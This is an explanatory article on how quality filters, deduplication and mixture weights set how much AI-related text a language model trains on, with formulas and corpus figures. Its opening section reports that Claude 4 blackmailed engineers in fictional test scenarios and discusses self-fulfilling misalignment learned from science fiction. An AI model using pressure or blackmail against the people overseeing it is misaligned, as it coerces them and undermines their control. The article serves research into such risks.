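# How filtering, deduplication and mixture weights decide how often a language model sees text about AI

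## What effective exposure is and how to compute it

Effective exposure is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) of a given kind that a language model trains on, counting every repeat. A large language model learns to write by predicting the next piece of text in a very large body of human writing, most of it from the web. Some of that writing is about artificial intelligence, including novels in which a computer turns on its crew, news reports about chatbots, and essays on what a future machine might want. The model's effective exposure to this text can be calculated, but not from how common the text is on the web alone, because developers discard most of what they collect, remove copies, and then decide how much the model will train on from each remaining source.

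Effective exposure matters because a model may adopt the behaviour of the AIs it reads about. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls the harmful version self-fulfilling misalignment and reports signs of it in experiments that varied the amount of such text. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined why Anthropic's Claude 4 had blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios. It concluded that the model had fallen back on expectations about AIs that it "most likely" learned from science fiction. This inference is hard to assess without some idea of how much science fiction the model read. Alexander Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, called the problem still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

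### From the crawl to the training text

The raw material is a crawl, a set of web page copies that a program saves as it follows links from site to site. Most open recipes start from Common Crawl, a public archive. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reports that the archive holds more than 250 billion pages, the oldest from 2007. A program called a tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens. The paper's open training corpus, also called Dolma, holds 2,318 billion words and 3,059 billion tokens, or about 1.3 tokens per word. Another tokenizer would give a slightly different total, so token counts from developers who use different tokenizers are not exactly comparable.

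*Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual next steps. Developers remove broken and duplicate documents, filter out text they judge to be low quality, and give each source a weight. A source's pool is the text that remains after the removals. Its mixture weight is the fraction of all training tokens that the developer draws from that pool, and the weights of all the sources add up to 1. One epoch is one full pass over a pool. The number of epochs can be fractional. At 0.5 epochs the model trains on about half of the pool, and at 3 epochs it trains on the whole pool three times.

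### The accounting

Take a source $s$, say web pages or books, with $R_s$ raw tokens. If $f_s$ is the fraction of those tokens that survives the filters, and $d_s$ the fraction of the remainder that survives deduplication, the pool is

$$U_s = R_s \times f_s \times d_s$$

Some developers deduplicate before they filter. The product is the same as long as each fraction is calculated from the text that reached that step.

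If the developer trains on $T$ tokens in all and gives the source a weight $w_s$, the exposure to that source and the number of epochs are

$$E_s = w_s \times T \qquad\qquad r_s = E_s / U_s$$

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, write the second relation as $r = h \cdot D_{total} / D_{target}$, where $h$ is the weight of a scarce source and $D_{target}$ is its number of unique tokens.

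The formula for exposure includes neither the raw size nor the pool size. If the developer has already fixed a source's weight, a harsher filter that halves the pool leaves exposure to the source unchanged, but each surviving page appears twice as often in training. Filtering still affects exposure in practice, because developers choose weights partly based on how much text they have.

You also can't tell from a weight alone how often the text repeats. *Daedalus-150M* (2026) describes a small model with a training budget of 59.9 billion tokens and a collection of everyday conversations of only about 400,000 tokens. At a weight of 2%, the conversations would have filled 1.2 billion tokens of training, so the model would have read each one about 3,000 times. The developers capped each source at four epochs and moved the excess weight to sources still below the cap.

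An AI narrative is a text, fictional or factual, that depicts an AI system acting or describes how AI systems behave. If a fraction $a_s$ of the tokens in each pool is AI narrative, total exposure to it is

$$E_{AI} = T \times \sum_s w_s a_s$$

This calculation assumes that training samples each pool evenly, but often it does not. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, divides its web pool into 480 parts by topic and quality to sample some more than others. Each part must then be treated as a separate source with its own weight and $a_s$. Many developers also finish the base model with midtraining, a short late stage on a smaller, more selective mix with its own $T$ and weights. Total exposure is the sum of the exposures from all stages.

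One more trap sits in $a_s$: it describes the pool, and the crawl may look quite different. Suppose AI narrative makes up a fraction $b_s$ of the raw text and survives filtering and deduplication at a rate $q_s$, while the source as a whole survives at $f_s d_s$. Then

$$a_s = b_s \times \frac{q_s}{f_s d_s}$$

If filtering and deduplication keep 10% of the robot stories but only 5% of the crawl overall, the stories' share of the pool is double their share of the crawl. Recipes usually give a survival rate for a whole source and rarely for a single subject, so it is safer to measure $a_s$ in the finished pool than to reuse a figure from the open web.

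### A toy case

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 billion tokens of web text and 20 billion tokens of books. Filtering keeps 10% of the web text and deduplication removes half of what remains, but both steps leave the books intact. The developer then trains a model on 100 billion tokens, 70% from the web and 30% from books.

| | Web | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Raw tokens, $R_s$ | 1,000B | 20B |
| Share of raw text | 98.0% | 2.0% |
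| Fraction surviving filters, $f_s$ | 10% | 100% |
| Fraction surviving deduplication, $d_s$ | 50% | 100% |
| Pool, $U_s$ | 50B | 20B |
| Share of the combined pool | 71.4% | 28.6% |
| Mixture weight, $w_s$ | 70% | 30% |
| Exposure, $E_s$ | 70B | 30B |
| Epochs, $r_s$ | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The model sees each book only 1.5 times, hardly more often than it sees each surviving web page, even though books rise about fifteenfold, from 2% of the raw text to 30% of the training text.

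Nearly all of the rise in books' share comes from what the developer removed from the web text. Removing 950 billion tokens of it raises books from 2.0% of the raw text to 28.6% of the combined pool, a factor of 14.6. The mixture weight then raises them to 30%, a factor of 1.05. Only this second step is upsampling, which means giving a source a larger share of the training tokens than it has of the pool (downsampling is the reverse). The gap between the sources is wider per raw token. The model reads a token of book text 1.5 times on average but a token of raw web text only 0.07 times, because 5% of web tokens survive and the model reads each survivor 1.4 times on average.

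Losses on this scale are realistic. The web collection in *Olmo 3* began with 252.6 billion documents. A first round of filters reduced it to 38.8 billion, and deduplication reduced it further to 9.7 billion. That leaves 3.8% of the documents, compared with 5% of the tokens in the toy case.

If 0.2% of the web pool and 1% of the book pool is AI narrative, total exposure is 100 billion × (0.7 × 0.002 + 0.3 × 0.01), or 440 million tokens, with 300 million from books and 140 million from the web. If the raw text had the same densities, it would contain 2 billion tokens of AI narrative from the web and 200 million from books. A count of the raw text would therefore show ten times as much AI narrative from the web as from books, but in training the web supplies less than half as much as books.

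### Documents, tokens and views

Share of documents, share of tokens and views per document are different quantities, and a sentence such as "1% of the data is about AI" could mean any of them. In the toy case, if an average web page has 1,000 tokens and an average book has 100,000, the combined pool holds 50 million pages and 200,000 books. Books are 0.4% of the documents and 28.6% of the tokens, and each book gets 1.5 views. Only the share of tokens goes into the exposure formula.

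Real corpora show the same gap between share of documents and share of tokens. Dolma's 56,000 books from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright works, make up one in 78,000 of its documents but one in 510 of its tokens. Reddit posts make up 8.6% of its documents but only 2.9% of its tokens. By Soldaini and colleagues' figures, a million average Reddit posts contain about as many tokens as 2,200 average books, so counting forum threads about AI can overstate their share of the tokens. Academic PDFs make up about 1% of the documents and 10% of the tokens in the pool for *Olmo 3*. In the German academic web collection of *RefinedGAW* (2026), PDFs are 9% of documents and 27% of tokens.

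The choice of unit also affects the survival fractions. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, examined 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl and found that 3.02% of those with any text held half of all the tokens. Common Crawl then cut off every file at one mebibyte, roughly a million bytes. This truncated 23.06% of the PDFs, but those files held 63.08% of the text, and two common extraction programs recovered little from what remained of them. Foppiano estimates that pipelines of that kind lost 55–62% of the collection's text. Counting documents would give a surviving fraction of 77%, and therefore a pool about twice as large as the real one.

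Many developers nonetheless report only documents kept. The conversion is easy if they also give lengths:

$$f_{tokens} = f_{documents} \times \frac{\text{mean length of kept documents}}{\text{mean length of all documents}}$$

Without the lengths, a document count is a rough stand-in, and it will be worst where a filter selects on size.

Views per document are the number of times the model reads a particular text, and epochs give only the average. If the developer shuffles the books and goes through them one and a half times, the model reads half of them twice and half once. If the developer draws books at random with replacement, the average is still 1.5, but the model never reads about 22% of the books and reads a few five times. Near-duplicates, which share most of their text without being identical, add to the count when deduplication misses them. In the toy case, a story that remains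 in the web pool as three near-duplicates gets 4.2 views, though the pool's epoch count is 1.4.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) controlled how many times a model saw chosen documents. They re-ran the official 50-billion-token midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, with those documents swapped into the data. They then compared the result with the released model, which had seen the same data except for the swaps. For research papers inserted up to 32 times, the model's improvement at predicting a paper grew almost in proportion to the number of views. All the inserted text made up 0.135% of the tokens, so even a small share of the data can include documents that the model sees dozens of times. Exposure is the same whether a model sees one story 32 times or 32 stories of the same length once each, although the training differs.

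### What published figures measure

Developers use different terms for these quantities, and "raw" is the most confusing. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) has a "Raw Size" column next to weights and epochs, but it gives the size of each source after extraction and filtering and before any repeats, so it corresponds to the pool $U_s$, not $R_s$. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) use "raw" in the same way and multiply each source's raw tokens by its epochs to get what they call effective tokens.

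Even effective tokens are planned amounts, and a training run may use fewer. Droste and colleagues describe a model, Soofi S, whose main training phase had about 23.05 trillion effective tokens planned but consumed about 20 trillion. The epoch counts in their table are therefore about 15% higher than what the model actually saw. A set of German web pages listed at 8.4 epochs, for example, got about 7.3. These corrections are approximate because the planned counts come from many different tokenizers. The final phase stopped after about 53% of its pool.

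A released corpus also doesn't record exactly what a model saw in training. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counts phrases in one version of Dolma as a proxy for OLMo 2's training data, and warns that the resulting rates are approximate because the actual mixture differed. Such a count can supply $a_s$ but not the weights.

Effective exposure counts every token the model reads, including masked ones. Developers sometimes mask tokens so that the model reads them but isn't trained to predict them, so a source's share of exposure can also differ from its share of the training signal. One mixture in *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) drew half of its tokens from mathematics, but mathematics made up only 43.58% of the unmasked tokens.

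### The steps of an estimate

1. Find the fraction of each source's tokens that the quality filters let through.
2. Find the fraction of the remainder that survives deduplication, and multiply to get the pool.
3. Read the weights and the training total from the published mixture table, and divide exposure by pool to get epochs. The recipes for GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, and for the Pile are the easiest place to learn this.
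4. For current recipes, repeat the calculation for every stage of training and for every part of a source that has its own weight.
5. Decide what a second, fourth or fortieth reading is worth next to a first.
6. Estimate the fraction of each pool that is AI narrative, and add up $T \times w_s \times a_s$ over the sources.
7. Set the total beside the amounts of AI text that changed a model's behaviour in experiments.

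## Working out what quality filters remove

Two kinds of quality filter determine a source's survival rate, $f_s$. Rules check things that a program can count or look up, such as a page's length, language, proportion of symbols or web address. Trained classifiers score each page by how closely it resembles text that the developer picked as an example of good writing.

Researchers have measured how survival rates vary by topic, author and genre, but those categories don't separate out text about AI. We therefore mostly have to infer from similar kinds of writing whether AI narrative passes quality filters more or less often than the average page.

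### Rules

The first round of filtering on Olmo 3's web collection used rules and kept 15.4% of the documents. The rules removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, as well as pages that were too short, too long or repetitive, had too many symbols or too few letters, or contained common spam phrases. A language detector removed everything not in English, and a last set of rules checked individual sentences.

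In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) applied similar rules to 1.6 trillion tokens of web text and also deduplicated it. This left 200 billion tokens, so the rules alone must have kept at least 12.5% of the tokens.

Most of these rules test a page's layout rather than its subject, but layout varies with genre. FineWeb, a public web corpus of 15 trillion tokens, excludes pages where at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters, and pages where duplicated lines hold at least 10% of the characters. A screenplay or a pasted conversation with a chatbot could fail the first test, and a forum thread in which each reply quotes the one before could fail the second. C4, an older web corpus, excludes any page containing a curly bracket, which must remove many programming tutorials, including those on neural networks. The rules make these effects likely, but their size is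 unknown.

C4 also excludes any page that contains a word from a list of offensive and sexual terms, including "sex". In a sample of 100,000 pages that the list removed, only 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Other groups were about science, medicine, law and politics. The list removed 42% of the pages that a dialect model classed as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English. A listed word in one scene or line of dialogue would remove a whole story about a robot companion. Replacing the list with a toxicity classifier may not help much. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that such classifiers often have racial and linguistic biases too.

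In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) made the broadest measurement of filtering rules on real websites. They collected 10.3 million English-language websites that had an "about" page, used that page to identify the site's topic and its owner's occupation, and ran ten filters on another page from the same site. One filter was the set of rules that DeepMind wrote for its language model Gopher and that others reused in many later recipes. These rules removed 25.9% of pages by individuals and 28.3% of pages by organisations. They removed 47% of pages from fashion sites and 40% from online shops, but only 19% from personal blogs and 20% from technology services. They also removed 38% of illustrators' pages, probably because a page of pictures has little text.

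Rules of this kind remove product lists and captions most often and continuous prose least often. Most AI narrative is continuous prose, so it probably passes them more often than the average page does. However, *propella-1* (2026), a paper on labelling training documents, cites a finding that standard rules remove 18% of high-quality tokens.

### GPT-3's random cut

A developer still has to turn a classifier's score into a decision to keep or drop a page. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish favoured text from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. The favoured text was Wikipedia, a set of books, and WebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Each crawled page got a score between 0 and 1. OpenAI then drew a random number for each page from a Pareto distribution, which gives mostly small values and a few large ones, and kept the page if the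 number was greater than 1 minus the score.

In the version of the distribution that OpenAI used, the chance that a draw $X$ exceeds some value $x$ is

$$P(X > x) = (1 + x)^{-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ controls how quickly large values become rare. Putting in $x = 1 - \text{score}$ gives the page's chance of survival:

$$P(\text{keep}) = (2 - \text{score})^{-\alpha}$$

OpenAI set $\alpha$ to 9.

| Score | Survival at α = 9 (GPT-3) | Survival at α = 3 (the Pile) |
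|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 9.4% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |

Even a page with a score of 0 has a 1 in 512 chance of being kept. OpenAI did this so the pool would include some text unlike the favoured collections. It chose 9 to match the spread of scores the classifier gave to WebText.

Gao and colleagues used the same rule for the web portion of the Pile, with a rebuilt version of WebText as the only favoured text and an α of 3. Their filter kept 23.9% of their Common Crawl sample, and at α = 9 it would have kept 6.0%. They chose 3 because it gave them the amount of text they needed, so a filter's strictness doesn't necessarily reflect anyone's view of the text.

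Changing α also changes the makeup of the surviving text. A page that scores 0.9 is 2.5 times as likely to survive as a page that scores 0.5 under the Pile's setting, and 16 times as likely under GPT-3's. A kind of AI narrative that tends to score around 0.5 would therefore be thinned out in the Pile and nearly absent from GPT-3's web pool, even if both developers had used the same classifier.

### Newer classifiers

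Developers have since changed both the favoured text and the cutoff. DCLM, a public benchmark for comparing ways to select training text, tested several sets of favoured text, training a 7-billion-parameter model on the top-scoring 10% of pages for each. It graded the models on 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. A mix like GPT-3's gave a result of 37.5, and Wikipedia alone gave 35.7. The best result, 41.0, came from a classifier whose favoured text was a set of instructions with answers, mostly written by GPT-4, together with popular answers from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

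Olmo 3's classifier builds on that recipe. Its positive examples are the same instruction set, ELI5 answers and two more collections of chatbot conversations. The developers use its scores to divide the web pool by quality instead of applying a single cutoff.

FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb selected for educational value. Its developers had Llama 3, a language model from Meta, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their usefulness in teaching schoolchildren, then trained a much smaller model to predict the ratings. They kept pages with a predicted score of 3 or more. The subset holds 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, so $f_s$ for this step is 8.7%.

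This kind of score is still in use. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers kept the top 50% of text by educational score in one phase of training and the top 35% in the next. They applied the filter while loading the data, so the same web source had a different $f_s$ in each phase.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that classifier filters improve models by removing bad text, and that the pages they keep do not closely resemble the texts the classifier was trained to favour. A pool selected with chatbot conversations as the model of good writing need not read like a chatbot. The paper also found that the scores reflect features with no clear connection to quality, such as length. A list of the favoured texts is therefore weak evidence about what ends up in the pool, and it is better to check which pages the classifier kept and removed.

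### Which kinds of AI text survive

Lucy and colleagues rebuilt several of the older classifiers and kept the 10% of pages that each one scored highest. If topic did not affect the scores, they would have kept 10% of the pages on every topic.

| Topic of the site | GPT-3's favoured text | The Pile's favoured text | Pages cited by Wikipedia (used for LLaMA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and media | 27% | 32% | 28% |
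| Film production | 24% | – | 23% |
| Writing and books | 24% | 20% | – |
| Research and universities | 22% | – | 22% |

A dash means the topic was not among the five that did best under that classifier. Property, home services, furniture and fashion did worst.

The evidence for FineWeb-Edu is less direct. Its developers trained one model on FineWeb and one on FineWeb-Edu, then measured each model's perplexity on many kinds of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so higher perplexity from the FineWeb-Edu model on one kind of text suggests that the filter removed writing of that kind.

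| Text the models had to predict | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv research papers | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia articles on philosophy | 14.2 | 12.9 |
| Wikipedia articles on computing | 15.6 | 16.1 |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Wikipedia articles on mass media | 14.4 | 18.1 |

News about AI probably passes the older classifiers at two and a half to three times the average rate, if it behaves like other news. These classifiers don't seem to favor accurate reporting. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's classifier, scored 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference between the two sets of scores. An invented story about a chatbot that turned on its owner should therefore be about as likely to pass as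 a careful report. It is much less clear how news fares under an educational score, since news reports seldom cover material on a school syllabus.

The figures for university sites look encouraging for research on AI, but pages on those sites are usually ordinary prose about research, and classifiers can treat full papers differently. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) applied the classifier that Google had used for its PaLM and GLaM models to the sources in the Pile. The classifier scored Wikipedia highest, followed by books and popular web pages, and gave low scores to academic papers, medical papers and code. FineWeb-Edu seems to have the opposite effect. Its developers aimed the ratings at school level so that Llama 3 would not favour technical pages such as arXiv abstracts, yet a model trained on the filtered data predicts arXiv papers far better. Many recipes take papers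 from a separate source that the web classifier isn't applied to, as Olmo 3 does with its academic PDFs, so the mixture weight matters much more than the classifier for those papers.

Forum arguments about AI are usually short and full of "I" and "you", and both features lower their scores under GPT-3's classifier. Gururangan and colleagues scored articles from American high-school newspapers, drawn from a collection of 910,000 pieces by 1,410 schools. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, first- or second-person pronouns lowered the score by 0.054 on average, and each doubling of length raised it by 0.088. The Pareto rule magnifies these small effects. Suppose a forum post of 250 tokens contains the word "I" and scores 0.5. By those averages, a similar piece of 1,000 tokens without such pronouns would score about 0.73. The forum post would have a 2.6% chance of being kept, and the longer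 piece a 12% chance.

That calculation is only a rough guide, because the averages come from teenagers' opinion pieces and all the features together explained about a third of the variation in scores. But its direction fits the other evidence. In *AboutMe*, the classifiers put 16–21% of blog pages in their bottom 10%, and the FineWeb-Edu model got noticeably worse at Reddit. The Olmo 3 and DCLM filters may score forums higher, or at least unevenly. ELI5 answers are part of the text these filters favour, so a patient explanation of how a chatbot works has a good chance of a high score, but an argument about whether it will kill everyone may not.

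Who wrote a page also affects whether a filter keeps it. The Pile's classifier kept 43% of pages from game developers' personal sites, 35% from data scientists' and 34% from software engineers', compared with an average of 10%. The rebuilt GPT-3 classifier also gave higher scores to school newspapers from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas. People in these groups probably write a disproportionate share of the web's text about AI. If so, the older classifiers would raise the share of AI text in the pool for reasons that have little to do with its subject.

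The choice of filter seems to matter most for fiction. The rebuilt GPT-3 classifier scored Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poetry lower than prose fiction, even amateur novels and fan fiction. A short story about a robot should therefore do reasonably well under that filter if it is written as ordinary prose. On an educational score, by contrast, a page earns its third point by introducing "key concepts relevant to school curricula", which few stories do. The rise in perplexity on books suggests that FineWeb-Edu lost some writing of this kind.

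*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* found that books in the Pile had high quality scores but also the most profane and sexual content of any source. A developer who runs a quality classifier and then a toxicity filter could therefore keep fiction at the first step and remove much of it at the second.

Some fiction is excluded before any filter runs. Gao and colleagues considered adding hundreds of gigabytes of fan fiction to the Pile, noting that most language-model datasets had no short fiction, but left it out because other sources were easier to obtain. They also collected a large archive of erotic stories but dropped it, partly because without the fan fiction it would have been their only source of short fiction. A survival rate for short stories in the Pile would not reflect either decision, because neither collection was part of the crawl.

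Older quality filters probably increased the share of film summaries, which contain many of the best-known stories about dangerous computers, while the newer educational filter probably reduced it. Three of the older classifiers kept 23–25% of pages from sites about film, although that group includes production companies as well as people who write about plots. FineWeb-Edu's developers sorted samples of both corpora by topic and found that "Entertainment, Film, Theater" had a smaller share after the educational filter. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles about mass media rose by about a quarter. Wikipedia's plot summaries often stay in the training data anyway, because many developers add Wikipedia as a separate source.

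These inferences from topic and genre deserve quite a lot of weight for FineWeb-Edu, but much less for DCLM's classifier. Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing, and recorded how each filter changed the mix. They then trained models on unfiltered pages drawn in the new proportions. For FineWeb-Edu, the mix alone gave up to 84% of the filter's improvement in test scores, so much of the filter's effect, as far as the tests can measure it, comes from choosing topics and formats. For DCLM's classifier, the mix alone did considerably worse. That classifier must depend more on differences between pages of the same type, and Olmo 3's classifier is closely related to it. Knowing that a page is a short story about AI is therefore much less useful for predicting whether these classifiers will keep it.

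### Measuring survival directly

The way to settle such questions is to run the filter on pages that somebody has already labelled. Take a random sample of the text as it stood just before the filter, label the AI narratives in it, and calculate each page's chance of survival. The ratio to look for is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{fraction of AI-narrative tokens that survive}}{\text{fraction of all tokens that survive}}$$

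This is the filter's part of the correction in the formula for $a_s$, so a $\rho$ of 2 doubles AI narrative's share of the source. With $\ell_i$ for the length of page $i$ in tokens and $p_i$ for its chance of survival, each of the two fractions is

$$\frac{\sum_i \ell_i p_i}{\sum_i \ell_i}$$

where the sums run over the AI narratives for the top fraction and over the whole sample for the bottom one. With a fixed cut, $p_i$ is either 0 or 1. With GPT-3's rule it is $(2 - \text{score}_i)^{-9}$, and using that probability gives a steadier answer than making the random draws.

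The tools for working out what quality filters remove are public. Gururangan and colleagues released their copy of GPT-3's classifier, and the developers of Olmo 3 released their own. Wettig and colleagues released models that label a page's topic and format, which would help separate forum threads from academic writing, for example.

The main difficulty is that AI narrative is rare. If it makes up 0.2% of pages, a random sample of a million pages contains about 2,000. If a tenth of those survive filtering, the estimated survival rate is based on 200 surviving pages and has a standard error of about 7% of its value. If the 2,000 pages are split equally among five kinds of narrative, the standard error for each kind is about 15%. Counting by tokens makes the uncertainty larger, because a few very long documents can dominate the total. Searching for words like "robot" or "chatbot" would find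 more examples for less work, but it would miss stories that use neither word, and filters may remove those stories at a different rate.

$\rho$ is easier to estimate when a developer has published the corpus from both before and after a filter. It equals AI narrative's share of the tokens after filtering divided by its share before, so estimating those two shares is enough. If the share were 0.2% in FineWeb and 0.3% in FineWeb-Edu, for example, $\rho$ would be 1.5. Since FineWeb-Edu keeps 8.7% of all tokens, it would then have kept 13% of the AI narrative.

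A single ratio for all AI text can hide a large change. Here is an invented case:

| Kind of AI text | Share before the filter | $\rho$ | Share after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum argument | 40% | 0.5 | 18% |
| News | 30% | 2.0 | 53% |
| Fiction | 20% | 0.7 | 12% |
| Research papers | 10% | 2.0 | 18% |

The overall ratio is 1.14, so the filter hardly changes the amount of AI text relative to everything else. But the model would now see more than four times as much AI news as AI fiction, up from 1.5 times before filtering. Anyone who suspects that models learn bad behaviour from science fiction in particular would find only the ratio for fiction of much use.

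The filters also need to run in the developer's order. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately and pointed out that real pipelines apply them one after another. If the rules have already removed the chat logs, the score a classifier would give them makes no difference. As with $f_s$ and $d_s$, each ratio has to be calculated from the pages that reached that step.

Finally, a ratio holds only for the cut at which it was measured. Suppose every AI story scored 0.9, every other page scored 0.5, and the stories were too rare to affect the average. The same classifier would give a $\rho$ of 2.5 with the Pile's α and 16 with GPT-3's.

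## Working out what deduplication removes

Deduplication sets $d_s$, the fraction of a source's filtered text that reaches the pool. Quality filters act on what a text is like, whereas deduplication acts on how many copies of it exist. If the developer keeps exactly one copy of everything, then

$$d_s = \frac{1}{\text{average number of copies of each distinct text}}$$

with longer texts counting for more in the average. Suppose the average text in a source occurs four times, so that $d_s$ is 0.25. If AI news in that source occurs eight times on average and amateur robot stories only twice, deduplication halves the news's share of the source and doubles the stories' share.

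As with quality filters, we mostly have to infer how deduplication affects narratives about AI, in this case from how the methods work and what kinds of copies they miss.

### Memorization

Developers remove copies partly because models memorize them. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found that over 1% of what models wrote without a prompt was copied word for word from the training data. One 61-word sentence occurred more than 60,000 times in the C4 dataset. Models trained on deduplicated text produced memorized passages about ten times less often and took fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy.

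In the same year, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that memorization rises much faster than the number of copies. A sequence that occurred ten times in the training data was generated about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once.

Deduplication then became routine, and more recent work is mostly about how many copies to keep. The later experiment by Banaei and colleagues found that prediction improved roughly in proportion to how often the model had seen a text, a gentler relationship than the steep curve for recitation. The results are compatible because reciting a passage is much harder than predicting it better. For narratives about AI, the steep curve probably matters most for famous lines, and the gentler one for everything else.

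### Three kinds of matching

Exact matching compares whole documents. A program computes a hash of each page's text and keeps one page per hash. A hash is a short value that is the same for identical texts and almost always different for others. This method takes little enough compute to run on hundreds of billions of pages, but two pages that differ only in a date get different hashes, so both are kept.

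Near-duplicate matching also compares whole documents but tolerates small differences. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of short word sequences in two documents, it is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

FineWeb's developers used sequences of five words, which makes the measure very sensitive to editing. An article of 1,000 words has 996 such sequences, and changing one word alters five of them. If an editor changes 10 scattered words, the two versions share 946 of 1,046 sequences, a similarity of 0.90. With 30 changed words, the similarity is 0.74. If the editor changes every tenth word, 90% of the words are still in place but the similarity is only 0.33.

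Substring matching finds long passages that recur in otherwise different pages. The standard tool is a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Identical passages sit next to each other in the list, so the program only needs to compare neighbours. Olmo 3's developers used a variant of this to mark passages of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 words, that occurred more than once. They deleted the repeats but kept at least one occurrence of each passage. They also removed short pieces of text left between two repeated passages.

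### MinHash

Computing the Jaccard similarity of every pair of pages on the web would take far too long. MinHash is a shortcut that estimates it from a short list of numbers per document. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe the version they used for FineWeb:

1. Split each document into its five-word sequences.
2. Use a hash function to turn every sequence into a number, and keep only the smallest number.
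3. Do this with 112 different hash functions. The resulting 112 numbers are the document's signature.
4. Divide the signature into 14 bands of 8 numbers.
5. Treat two documents as duplicates if they agree on all 8 numbers in at least one band.
6. Join matching documents into clusters, and keep one document from each cluster at random.

The method works because every distinct sequence in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest hash. The documents have the same minimum only if they share the sequence that produces it, so the chance that they agree on one number in the signature equals their Jaccard similarity, $s$.

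The rest follows from there. With $r$ numbers in a band, the chance of agreeing on the whole band is $s^r$, and the chance of failing to is $1 - s^r$. With $b$ bands, the chance of failing on all of them is $(1 - s^r)^b$, so

$$P(\text{match}) = 1 - (1 - s^r)^b$$

At a similarity of 0.5, FineWeb's settings give $0.5^8 = 0.0039$ for one band and $1 - 0.9961^{14}$, or 5%, for all 14. RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus, used 450 bands of 20, and the same formula gives a much sharper cutoff:

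| Similarity, $s$ | FineWeb (14 bands of 8) | RefinedWeb (450 bands of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 99% | over 99.9% |

RefinedWeb's settings need 9,000 hashes per document. Penedo and colleagues accepted more errors near the threshold to save computing power and storage.

Clustering adds some removals that the formula doesn't cover. If documents A and B both match C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B don't match each other. A chain of small revisions can therefore link a first draft to a final version that shares little of its wording. Some developers check the candidates more carefully. Olmo 3's developers computed the actual Jaccard similarity of every pair of web pages within a cluster. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model from the company Reflection, whose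 developers compared candidate pairs by counting the tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one document into the other. They skipped this check for some very large clusters and very long documents.

### Published removal rates

OpenAI removed near-duplicates within each of GPT-3's datasets, using 10 hashes per document to find them, and also removed any Common Crawl page that was already in WebText. Together these steps shrank the data by an average of 10%.

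Gao and colleagues also used 10 hashes, with a similarity threshold of about 0.5. They found that 28% of OpenWebText2, their rebuilt WebText, and 26% of their Common Crawl sample were duplicates. They had already removed repeated web addresses from OpenWebText2, so its duplicates were near-copies at different addresses.

Newer web collections lose much more:

| Collection | Method | Removed |
|---|---|---|
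| GPT-3 | Near-duplicates | about 10% of size |
| The Pile, OpenWebText2 | Near-duplicates | 28% of documents |
| The Pile, Common Crawl | Near-duplicates | 26% of documents |
| Olmo 3, web | Exact | 67% of documents |
| | then near-duplicates | 23% of the remaining documents |
| | then substrings | 14% of the remaining bytes |
| Olmo 3, academic PDFs | Near-duplicates | 2.3% of documents |
| Beam, web | Exact | 60% of documents |
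| | then near-duplicates | 53% of the remaining tokens |

Beam's figure for near-duplicates leaves out pages in languages other than English, which Reflection processed separately.

These rates aren't directly comparable, mainly because the collections started with different numbers of copies. Olmo 3's web collection combines 104 crawls, so a page that stayed online for years may have entered it dozens of times. The PDF collection already contained only unique files before near-duplicate matching began. GPT-3's rate is an average over several datasets, and OpenAI measured it after its quality filter had removed most of the crawl.

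They also differ in units. Olmo 3's three steps reduced the number of web pages by 75%, but substring removal shortens pages and hardly changes their number. If the deleted pages were of average length, the surviving fraction of the text is about $0.33 \times 0.77 \times 0.86 = 0.22$. That is roughly an eighth less than the surviving fraction of pages, so using 0.25 for $d_s$ would overstate how much text remains.

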